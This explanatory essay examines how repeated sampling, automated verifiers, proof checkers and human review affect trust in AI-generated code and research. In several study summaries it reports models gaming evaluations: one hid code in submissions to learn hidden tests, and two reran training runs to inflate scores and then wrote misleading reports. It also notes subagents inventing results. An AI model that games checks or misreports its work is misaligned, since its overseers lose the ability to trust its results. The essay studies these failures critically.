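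Repeated sampling requires especially accurate tests, because they have to sort many different attempts at the same task. The SWEPatchTest study, also in the audit, ran generated tests on a large pool of patches for each of 619 tasks. For 59% of tasks, the best setup wrote tests that failed on the original bug and passed on the developers' fix. The tests also classified every other patch in the pool the same way as the benchmark on only 9% of tasks. The 9% figure depends on the size of the pool, since one misclassified patch is enough to fail a task, but an agent that makes many attempts creates such a pool.

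### What a proof checker guarantees

Formal proofs are the best case for retrying. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed logical rules. Unless the kernel has a bug, it never accepts an invalid proof. That makes f zero, so the acceptance formula gives 100% for any p above zero, and an accepted proof is equally trustworthy however many attempts it took.

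The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement under the stated assumptions, but it cannot check whether that statement means what people intended. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets an author leave a step unproved, so a reliable system has to reject proofs that use it.

*SWE-PROOF* provides a formal specification, a precise statement of what the corrected code must do, for each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. One bug made the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a graph. The specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each side of the box to touch one. Without the second requirement, a program could return an absurdly large box and still have a valid proof that it meets the specification.

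Ma and colleagues compared three settings for Claude Opus 4.8, averaged here over three verification systems where the model used them:

| Setting | Bugs fixed according to the benchmark's tests |
|---|---|
| No specification | 85.0% |
| Model writes its own specification and proof | 84.8% |
| Model receives a correct specification | 95.1% |

Part of the gain in the last row comes from the specification revealing which functions to change. Telling the model only where to make the change raised the rate to 88.2%, and a correct description of the goal added about seven more points. Proving a program correct against the model's own description did not raise the rate.

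When the model wrote specifications from the bug report alone, only 56% passed an audit by three AI reviewers. The most common flaw, in 42.5% of cases, was describing only part of the required behavior. Retrying can make this worse if the model is also allowed to rewrite the specification, because a weak specification is easier to satisfy. The false positives are then valid proofs of the wrong statement.

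Proofs about software also depend on how well the formal version matches the real program. The proofs in *SWE-PROOF* cover a translation of the changed code and assume certain facts about the functions it calls. Ma and colleagues test the translation and the assumptions with many random inputs and AI auditors, but they don't prove that either is correct.

In pure mathematics, the statement still needs checking even though there is no real program for it to match. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials of degree d whose inputs are zeros and ones and whose output lies between 0 and 1. It says that at least one input has an influence of at least (v/d)^C on the output, where v is the output's variance and C is a constant. If true, it implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical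 computer needs.

In November 2026, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence and running a non-public Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has been certified in Lean and that human experts have also worked through and understood it.

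With the certificate, nobody has to search the proof for a faulty step, but someone still has to read the formal statement and confirm, for example, that the same C works for every degree d. If C could change with d, the statement would be much weaker, and Lean would also accept a proof of it. The consequence for quantum computers needs a further argument, which a certificate covers only if someone has formalized that argument too.

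## Research tasks where an experiment scores the attempts

In some AI research tasks, an experiment can score each attempt, so nobody has to read and judge it. An agent that changes a training recipe can train a model with the new recipe and measure the model's loss, or prediction error. An agent that rewrites a program can time it. The system makes many attempts and uses these measurements to keep the best. Repeated sampling suits these tasks better than any others in AI research, because the score measures what the researcher wants to improve.

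*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that writes the code for ideas sampled from language models and tests them in parallel GPU experiments. An evolutionary search, which uses the results of earlier ideas to propose new ones, found a post-training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* reports a gain in program speed from TTT-Discover, a method that keeps training a model while it works on a problem. TTT-Discover improved on the best human versions of a GPU program used in the protein-folding system AlphaFold by more than 15%. The engineers who had set the task thought the new program's strategy was similar to the best human ones but better executed.

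### What it costs to test an attempt

Timing a program takes seconds, but testing a training recipe takes a training run. If model calls cost m per attempt and a training run costs t, then testing k attempts once and repeating the winner r times costs

k(m + t) + r·t.

Suppose model calls cost $20 per attempt, an hour on an H100 (a data-center GPU) costs $2.50, and we test ten attempts and then repeat the winner five times. If each training run takes one hour, the total is about $240, of which $200 is for model calls. But realistic runs can be far larger. The sample tasks of OpenRSI, which is building a benchmark of full-scale model development, take between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run. For its pretraining task, which takes 18,432 hours, the same plan would cost about $690,000, with model calls still only $200 of the total.

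Researchers usually avoid this by experimenting on small models. The score then accurately measures the small model but is only indirect evidence about the large one. The AI company Prime Intellect ran one of the largest public tests of research agents on a model with 124 million parameters. It is not convinced that the winning methods would work in real training.

Spending more on a research agent doesn't reliably improve the result either. *RSIGym* (2026) gave six agents $500 per run to improve a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The agents' total spending across five runs ranged from $162 to $2,084, but their ranking did not match their spending. Doubling the limit for two of the agents on two benchmarks gave mixed results. Claude Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and its score fell by six points.

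### Many short runs or one long run

*RE-Bench* is the standard early comparison of agents and people on such tasks. Wijk and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, released it in 2024 and published it in 2025. They compared agents' attempts with 71 attempts by human experts in seven machine learning engineering environments.

The comparison gave agents and people the same total time but let them divide it into separate runs, with only the best score counting. An agent could spend eight hours on one long run or on 16 half-hour runs. This is best-of-k with the experiment as the scorer. Agents led when the total was two hours, but people gained more from longer budgets. A likely reason is that agents write and test code much faster than people, but separate short runs can't build on each other, while a person working for eight hours can keep building on earlier work.

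Those results describe models from 2024. Stanford's AIMS Lab has collected later results from METR's published logs, which record each run as a pass or a fail. On *RE-Bench*, o3 passed 19% of the time, GPT-5 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. The collection has no newer Claude model, but a 97% pass rate leaves little room to measure further improvement. These pass rates can't be compared directly with the original curves, which used continuous scores.

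Joel Becker of METR argued in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026) that benchmarks often understate what AI can do because they allow it too little labor. On RE-Bench, he and his colleagues expected the gains from extra attempts to level off, but with more data they found no leveling off. A single attempt usually reaches a plateau, but a simple program can run many short attempts in sequence and keep the best, because agents can usually see their score while they work.

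Becker sees the same problem in other benchmarks:

- PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours to post-train a model, but some agents stop after two to four.
- In the original PaperBench results, people scored about twice as high as the best agent at replicating papers, but they had four times as long.
- On WeirdML, an agent spends at most a few dollars on a task that would take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars of labor.

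He proposes letting an agent spend until its performance stops improving or until it costs more than a person would.

This is a good argument about labor, but labor is only the m in our formula. When each attempt needs a large training run, t makes up most of the cost, so extra attempts are expensive even if the agent is cheap. If the scores are roughly normal, further gains also take increasingly many runs, and doubling the gain from the best of ten runs would take more than 500.

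Picking the highest score also favors attempts that cheat. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected attempts to cheat more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the result depended heavily on how it counted those attempts. The model sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. If one run in 20 gets the top score by cheating, picking the best of 20 will select a cheating run about 64% of the time.

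More recent work measures how well an agent uses a long run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the choice of experiments from the coding. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed Claude Opus 4.8 agent wrote and ran the code. Each run had up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each of the eight tasks.

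The study's main measure is the compute multiplier, the GPU time the experts need to reach a score divided by the GPU time the model needs. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about one thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because Jaffe and Sherburn averaged six runs per model on each task but used only the best expert's attempt.

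A multiplier of 2.3 means reaching the same result in less than half the time on the same GPU. It doesn't mean the model could match the experts by running several short attempts in parallel. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while more GPUs only allow more experiments per round.

### The luckiest training run

Two training runs with the same recipe rarely get the same score, because the starting weights and the order of the data depend on a random seed. Experiment scores are therefore noisy, and picking the highest one favors lucky runs, as it did in best-of-N with normally distributed errors.

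Suppose 20 agents each propose one change to a training recipe that gives 70% accuracy on a validation set, the data used to compare attempts. Nineteen of the changes do nothing, and one adds 1.5 points. Accuracy also varies with the random seed, with a standard deviation of one point between runs. If the system trains each version once and keeps the one with the highest score, that score averages 72.1%, which looks like a gain of 2.1 points. But the useful change has the highest score only 38% of the time, so the real gain averages about 0.6 points.

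The remedy is to rerun the leading candidates with new seeds:

| Plan | Training runs | Chance of picking the useful change |
|---|---|---|
| One run per change, keep the best | 20 | 38% |
| Two runs per change, keep the best average | 40 | 60% |
| One run per change, then four new runs for each of the top five, keep the best new average | 40 | 73% |

The last two plans use the same number of runs, but the third spends half of them on the five changes most likely to be useful. It ignores the first-round scores when choosing the winner, because luck helped put those changes in the top five. The winner's new average is still the highest of five, so it also tends to be slightly too high. A fair estimate of the gain needs another set of runs that weren't used to choose the winner.

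Rerunning an experiment with new seeds doesn't remove the luck that comes from the choice of validation questions. With 1,000 questions and 70% accuracy, that choice typically moves the score by about 1.4 points. A change that happens to suit those questions will do well on every rerun, so the final score should come from questions that nobody used to choose the winner.

In TasteVal, the model sees only validation scores, and its result is the score of its chosen submission on a hidden test set. Among submissions that broke the rules, the most common violation was training on the validation data. Anthropic also reported results on held-out data in its study of agents working on weak-to-strong training, and included tests from different sources. For example, the coding agents worked with easy to medium problems but were also tested on harder ones.

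In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), 18 models made 153 attempts to train a small GPT model to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. Each attempt had eight H200 GPUs, and the longest lasted more than eight days. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe on eight fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859. A recipe whose true average was exactly 3.28 would pass only about once in 1,000 claims. But if an agent made 100 independent claims with such recipes, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one would pass.

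The baseline recipe took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 cut the baseline to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap between them, while GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. These are each model's best results, usually from at least three runs, and Fable 5 had the most time. However, Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared models after equal time or equal numbers of experiments.

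Nearly all the models found the same winning ideas, which were all similar to existing methods, but they differed in how they handled noise. Weaker models dropped an idea after one seed, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. In our example, a change that adds half a point would score below the baseline in 31% of single runs, so an agent that tests each idea once will discard many small improvements. Stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds and ran eight only when the result seemed worth it. They also retested old failures after the recipe changed. One late retest by Fable 5 saved 31 steps.

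Some agents compared recipes on the same seed, which let them detect smaller differences with the same amount of compute. Rerunning one recipe on the same seed changes the loss slightly, because GPU calculations aren't perfectly repeatable, but this noise is much smaller than the difference between seeds. Prime Intellect had deliberately not mentioned this method, and agents discovered it in 42 of about 100 runs.

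### When a higher score isn't a discovery

A score can be accurate and still leave out what makes a result valuable. The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes the results. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong baseline to beat, but no internet access.

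On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores at similar training times and left out improvements that broke the task's rules. The improvement also seems to have come from copying methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look good, which is the same error as keeping the best score in our example. Their reasoning shows that they knew the reruns would inflate the scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only briefly and only for some metrics. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns.

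The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described the mechanisms in detail and barely acknowledged earlier work, even when the models' reasoning showed they had drawn on it. Most of this wasn't strictly false, so a reader who checked each statement separately could still get the wrong impression.

Fable 5 fell short of the original score even when the researchers gave it the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

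The evidence comes from one method and only a few models, so we can't tell from it how often agents would succeed on other research problems. The inflated results matter more for repeated sampling because they show how an agent can corrupt a selector that looks objective. If the agent decides which runs to report, the system chooses only among scores the agent has already selected.

### Research questions without a score

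Many research questions have no numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when data doesn't fit the assumptions of a model for tabular data. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would for a top conference.

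Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, credits for GPU experiments and access to the internet. The agents handled all the engineering, including literature searches, broken GPU environments and hundreds of experiments. Both papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Reviewers criticized dense writing, hand-picked or artificial data, and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. One reviewer called it "a huge leap" to go from a few failed signals to the claim that no useful signal exists.

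The agents' first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with, but the agents rejected them after small, weak experiments and settled for less interesting claims. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

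Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Subagents invented or misrepresented results in five cases, but the main agent caught all of them before the final draft. The agents reported their negative results honestly, but the papers failed because of poor research decisions.

The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. The core team also says it doubts that runaway self-improvement is near. But automated reviewers found many of the same faults, and another run on the second question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, showed most of the same failures.

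### What more attempts could have repaired

The agents committed early to one idea, and more attempts could probably have helped with that. They had proposed several reasonable hypotheses and had the money to pursue more of them. A system could assign each hypothesis to a separate agent and require a properly sized experiment before the agent drops it. This requirement matters more than the number of agents, because ten agents running equally weak tests could reject ten good ideas.

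Kirgis and colleagues think more time would have produced longer papers with the same central faults. That is a reasonable guess about letting one agent continue, but it applies less to starting many agents separately, which they didn't test. With only two papers graded, it is still possible that one attempt in 20 would be good. The main runs produced better papers than pilot runs without extended reasoning, so using more compute within each attempt may help too.

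Someone would still have to find the good paper. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft through 15 rounds of revision, and its criticisms overlapped with those of the human experts. It may be able to recognize bad research, or it may reject everything, and there is no way to tell without a good paper to test it on. Another automated reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. A system that used that reviewer's scores to pick the best of 20 papers would risk choosing the one it overrated most.

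The reviewers' comments didn't lead to better research either. The agents usually responded to serious objections by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. Sampling more revisions of the same paper probably wouldn't help unless at least one replaced the weak experiment.

In Epoch AI's test, new seeds and equal training times would have removed the false gains but would not have improved the methods. More attempts would help only if one of them contained a better idea and carried it out well. Ten more attempts at the same budget would take 30,000 GPU-hours per model, and because the write-ups were misleading, a person would have to check the runs behind each write-up.

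## How far repeated sampling replaces human review

An extra bug fix from GPT-5.4 nano cost about 11 cents, while an engineer's time to read it can easily cost $50. If a selector made the error rate among the selected fixes low enough, the engineer could stop reading them. How low the rate has to be depends on how much harm an error does and how many errors the engineer would have caught.

### When a review pays for itself

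Suppose that a share q of delivered results are wrong, that reviewing one result costs h, that the reviewer catches a share d of the errors, and that an error nobody catches costs L. Each review then prevents an average loss of qdL, so it pays for itself only if

q > h / (dL).

If a human review costs $50 and catches 80% of errors, and an undetected error costs $10,000, review saves more than it costs when more than 0.625% of results, or one in 160, are wrong.

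The agent with ten attempts at one bug fell far short of that, delivering a wrong fix 21% of the time with the lenient verifier and about 4.5% of the time with the strict one. With the same $50 reviewer, a team should skip review of the lenient verifier's fixes only if an undetected error costs less than about $300. For the strict verifier's fixes, the limit is about $1,400. Extra attempts make the strict verifier practical, so they let the team skip review on tasks where an undetected error costs nearly five times as much.

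The team also has to know q before it can drop review. If audits catch every error, k audits in a row find none with probability (1 − q)^k. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below the threshold, the team needs enough clean audits to bring this probability under 5% for a system exactly at the threshold:

| Cost of an undetected error | Error rate above which review pays | Clean audits needed | Cost of the audits |
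|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 62.5% | 4 | $200 |
| $1,000 | 6.25% | 47 | $2,350 |
| $10,000 | 0.625% | 478 | $23,900 |
| $100,000 | 0.0625% | 4,792 | $239,600 |

For small error rates, the number of audits needed to justify skipping human review is about 3 divided by the threshold, which here is several hundred. The threshold is h/(dL) and each audit costs h, so the audits cost about 3dL in total, regardless of the cost of a single review. Here that is 2.4 times the cost of one undetected error. A team that already reviews everything has no extra audits to pay for and only needs to record what it finds.

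If the audits are ordinary reviews that miss 20% of errors, the team needs about 600 rather than 478. A good system can also fail the test by chance. If its true error rate is half the threshold, it gets through 478 audits without an error only 22% of the time, so the team will probably need a longer test that allows a few errors. The result applies only to the system the team tested. A new model can change the error rate, and so can a higher limit on attempts, since late acceptances are wrong more often.

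### How long a reviewer should look

The share of errors that a reviewer catches depends partly on how long the reviewer looks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice. If a result contains an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of still having missed it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ). Fixing an error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes, and an undetected one costs c minutes of somebody's time later. The expected total is then

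V + qR + q(c − R)e^(−V/κ).

Setting the derivative with respect to V to zero gives the best reviewing time, V = κ ln(q/q₀), where q₀ = κ/(c − R). If q is below q₀, the reviewer shouldn't look at all. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is ten hours, so q₀ is about 0.85%.

At the best V, the share of results still wrong after review is q·e^(−V/κ), which equals q₀ whatever the original error rate was. If repeated sampling cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%, a reviewer who follows this rule spends less than one minute on each result instead of 12. Either way, 0.85% of the results are still wrong after review, so the only benefit is the time saved. Fewer errors get through only if sampling pushes the error rate below 0.85%, or if something makes errors quicker to find, such as a link from each figure to its source.

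The constant 0.85% depends on the assumed detection curve, and Lijo finds that it changes under other curves. The model also uses a single κ for all errors. If a selector removes the errors that are easy to spot, the remaining ones take longer to find. With a κ of 10 minutes instead of 5, q₀ doubles to 1.7%, and a reviewer who faces a 1% error rate should stop looking even though each error does as much harm as before.

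### What maintainers reject

In software, the usual substitute for a human reviewer is a test suite. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often patches that pass the tests would also satisfy a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into it. Four maintainers reviewed patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified bugs in scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They saw 296 AI patches from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch.

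The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches are accepted 34% of the time scores 50%. Averaged over the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

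The 68% baseline comes from only 47 patch reviews, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the bug or had bugs of their own, some broke other code, and some were of poor quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the bug. Claude Opus 4 passed more often still, and much of its gain came from patches whose only fault was poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

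METR warns against reading this as a limit on what the agents can do. Human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer's comments, but each agent got only one attempt. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which favored the agents. All five models are more than a year old, and there is only weak evidence on whether the gap grows or shrinks as models improve.

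Failing the tests was much stronger evidence that a patch was bad than passing was that it was good. The maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 bugs and would have accepted a patch for only one of them. OpenAI's audit found many more overly strict tests, but it covered bugs that a model had repeatedly failed to fix. For a typical bug, a failed test is a good reason not to send a patch for human review.

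### Which of these faults more attempts could remove

The reasons for rejection suggest where repeated sampling would help, though METR did not test it. A better selector could probably remove many of the patches that don't fix the bug or break other code, as long as another attempt is correct. Running all of a project's tests exposes some of these bad patches, and tests from the other attempts can expose more.

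Poor code quality is harder to remove by repeated sampling. A style checker can enforce a project's written rules, and a checklist based on the code can cover some of the unwritten ones. But an agent that writes wordy code probably does so on nearly every attempt, so the selector has nothing better to choose. Revising the code in response to a maintainer's comment is likely to help more than another attempt, because the comment identifies what to change, while a new attempt only varies at random.

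Some rejections depend on one maintainer's judgment. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches, yet rated 85% of those patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready. If maintainers disagree, a selector could learn one maintainer's preferences and still choose patches that another might reject.

Wrong rejections also make review less attractive. If the reviewer in the $50 example sends back 32% of correct results, and each wrong rejection costs $100 in unnecessary rework, the threshold rises from 0.625% to about 1%.

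### AI reviewers beside human ones

Reviewing a finished piece of research is harder than choosing among attempts, which is what the AI judges in earlier sections did. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared AI reviewers with human ones. They collected the original human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and had three AI agents review the same manuscripts. The agents could read the supplementary files and code, and could search the web. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 individual criticisms from the human and AI reviews, without treating either as the standard.

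| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer, but more of their correct ones mattered. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewer is too large to be easily explained by chance. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2 at least as good as the best human reviewer on 49% of papers.

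The AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms each and had to quote evidence for every one, which may have helped them. Human reviews averaged nearly nine criticisms and followed no such template. Human reviewers would probably also score higher if they had to pick five points and document them.

The AI reviewers repeated one another far more than people did. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 21% of comparisons, against about 3% for two people and 5% for a person and an AI reviewer. One AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's points, about the same as a second human reviewer did. Three AI reviewers together raised 46%, but would have raised about 61% if they had found points independently. By this measure, the first AI reviewer on a panel is about as useful as another person, but the second and third add less.

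Most of the false criticisms arose because the AI reviewers didn't know a subfield's methods well enough, lost track of material in long papers, or were too harsh about minor issues. An AI reviewer with this last fault would reject good work if it were used as a verifier. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should work alongside human reviewers and not replace them.

### What human reviewers miss

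The same study gives reason to doubt that human review catches 80% of errors. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in any human review of the paper, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct. These criticisms were somewhat less important on average, but nearly half were significant and well supported.

Human reviewers also miss problems that their colleagues notice. A second human reviewer raised only 26% of the first one's points. If we treat those points as a sample of everything there was to find, the second reviewer had about a 26% chance of finding any one of them. This is a pessimistic estimate of d, because not every criticism is an error and reviewers sometimes leave out points they consider minor, but it is far below 80%. With a d of 26%, the threshold in the $50 example would rise from 0.625% to 1.9%, so a less thorough reviewer is worth paying for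 on fewer results, even though more errors get through.

Human reviewers' verdicts vary as much as their criticisms. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An AI selector that agrees with a human verdict 70% of the time may do so about as often as a second human committee would, so agreement with people doesn't measure how often either is right.

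### A reviewer who trusts too much

A reviewer who thinks a system is more reliable than it is will check too little. In the model of reviewing time, suppose the true error rate is 10% but the reviewer believes it is 1%. The reviewer saves about 12 minutes per result but lets through ten times as many errors. After counting the harm from those errors, the net loss is 33.5 minutes per result. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate by a factor of ten loses only about 7 minutes, so it is much better to overestimate the error rate than to underestimate it.

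In an experiment published in October 2026, Lijo tested over-trust in AI reviewers rather than human ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed one-page briefs that gave three financial figures for each of three companies, some with one planted error. The model could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its prompt set the time for each lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to an undetected error at ten hours. Checking all nine lines would take 27 minutes, which saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs have an error.

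When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer checked something in all 40 briefs and no error got through. When the prompt gave it as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the same briefs, and nine briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the time values set in the prompt, checking less saved 21 minutes and caused 135 minutes of harm per brief.

The false error rate made the model look up lines less often, but it did not make the model worse at spotting mistakes. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. A warning hardly helped. In a third set of reviews, the prompt gave the error rate as 3% but added that the reviewer should treat such claims as unverified. In 26 of 40 cases, the model wrote that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

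In repeated sampling, the reviewer usually sees the selector's verdict along with the result. A reviewer who hears that a patch was chosen from ten attempts, or that five judges approved it, may assume that the error rate is low. Lijo didn't test labels of this kind. It is probably safer to show the reviewer the result first and the verdict afterwards. Lijo cites work by Alexopoulos and colleagues on AI code review in which removing misleading information restored the reviewer's accuracy, but warning against it did not.

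There is some evidence about people, but it is less direct. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants worked on a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly:

| Consultants' help | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% |

The consultants with GPT-4 were faster and more often wrong, as we would expect if they trusted it too much. But Lijo points out that they may have had little to lose from a wrong answer, in which case they would have checked little even if they had known the model's error rate. Neither the AI experiment nor this one shows how much less carefully an experienced reviewer would check an answer after seeing that a selector had approved it.

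Trusting Claude Haiku 5.5 without a full check was justified in this experiment. It made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so its error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence, well under the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worthwhile. Sonnet checked every line of 20 of these briefs and corrected nothing. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet do the job alone.

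### Routine errors and errors that look right

The argument for replacing human review with sampling is that most errors are routine, and people shouldn't spend their time on errors a test can find. Review time already limits the speedup from using a model. Lijo cites figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, in which an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 writes a draft in about 4.5 minutes. An expert who accepts 39% of the drafts and redoes the other tasks from scratch works only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. If sampling and a good selector raised the share of acceptable drafts to 70%, the speedup would be about 1.7. Even if every draft were acceptable, the speedup couldn't exceed 3.6 unless review took less time.

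A selector can reduce human review by identifying the results that most need checking. Suppose a team has 1,000 results. The attempts agreed on 900, of which 0.3% are wrong, and disagreed on 100, of which 12% are wrong. At $50 per review, checking the 100 costs $5,000 and prevents $96,000 of harm, while checking the 900 costs $45,000 and prevents only $21,600. The team should spend its time on the 100. This conclusion depends on the 0.3% error rate, which the team can establish only by auditing several hundred of the results on which the attempts agreed. It can't assume the rate is low, because in some of the voting experiments near-unanimous answers were wrong about half the time.

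The argument against human review after selection is that the remaining errors look right, so reviewers tend to miss them too. Suppose ten of 100 results are wrong, and a reviewer catches 95% of the eight obvious errors but only 20% of the two subtle ones. The reviewer then catches eight of the ten errors on average. If a selector first removes the eight obvious errors, reviewing 100 results at $50 each still costs $5,000 but catches only 0.4 errors on average. At $10,000 per error, that saves $4,000, which is less than the review costs.

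Both arguments hold in this example. The selector fully replaces the ordinary review, because the results contain two errors either way. Neither catches many of the subtle errors, and the people who used to read the results may now think that no errors remain. A specialist who charges $150 per result and catches 80% of the subtle errors would prevent an average loss of $160 per review, so a more thorough review might still be worthwhile.

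It is hard to say how often real errors divide up this way. The false positives in software suggest that many do, since a patch that skips a safety check can pass every existing test. Best-of-N selection can make the problem worse, because it tends to pick attempts the scorer rates too highly, and a person may overrate them for the same reasons. In research, the write-ups that Owen and Bye examined could mislead a reader who checked each statement separately. I expect sampling to replace most first-pass code review where tests are good, but much less of the review of research papers, where most claims have no test.

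A team that stops reviewing everything can still audit a random sample, but a small sample detects problems slowly. Suppose a new model raises the error rate to 3%, and the team reviews one result in 20 and catches 80% of the errors in the results it reviews. On average, the team will find its first error after about 830 results, and by then about 25 wrong results will have gone out.

### Who decides what is worth doing

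The leading AI companies still involve people in most of this work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research but humans remain involved. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute.

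That 88% does not measure how much checking people do, because steering a change means deciding what it should achieve rather than finding its bugs, and a person may also have reviewed some of the other 12%. Better selectors could reduce the need to correct an agent's code, but they would help less with changes where a person has to choose the goal.

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a topic or a field and told them to make correct and useful progress, but supplied no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed each result. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization and physical science. The researchers have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months.

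Other scientists face a smaller version of this backlog. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Among those whose work AI speeds up, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

A reviewer of such a backlog has to decide whether each result is correct, new and useful to anyone. These questions are easiest to separate in mathematics, where correctness can be tested with a proof checker. In September 2026, about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. As with any Lean proof, people still had to check the formal statement. They also had to judge what the result achieves, since "the Navier–Stokes problem" usually refers to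 the version without an outside force.

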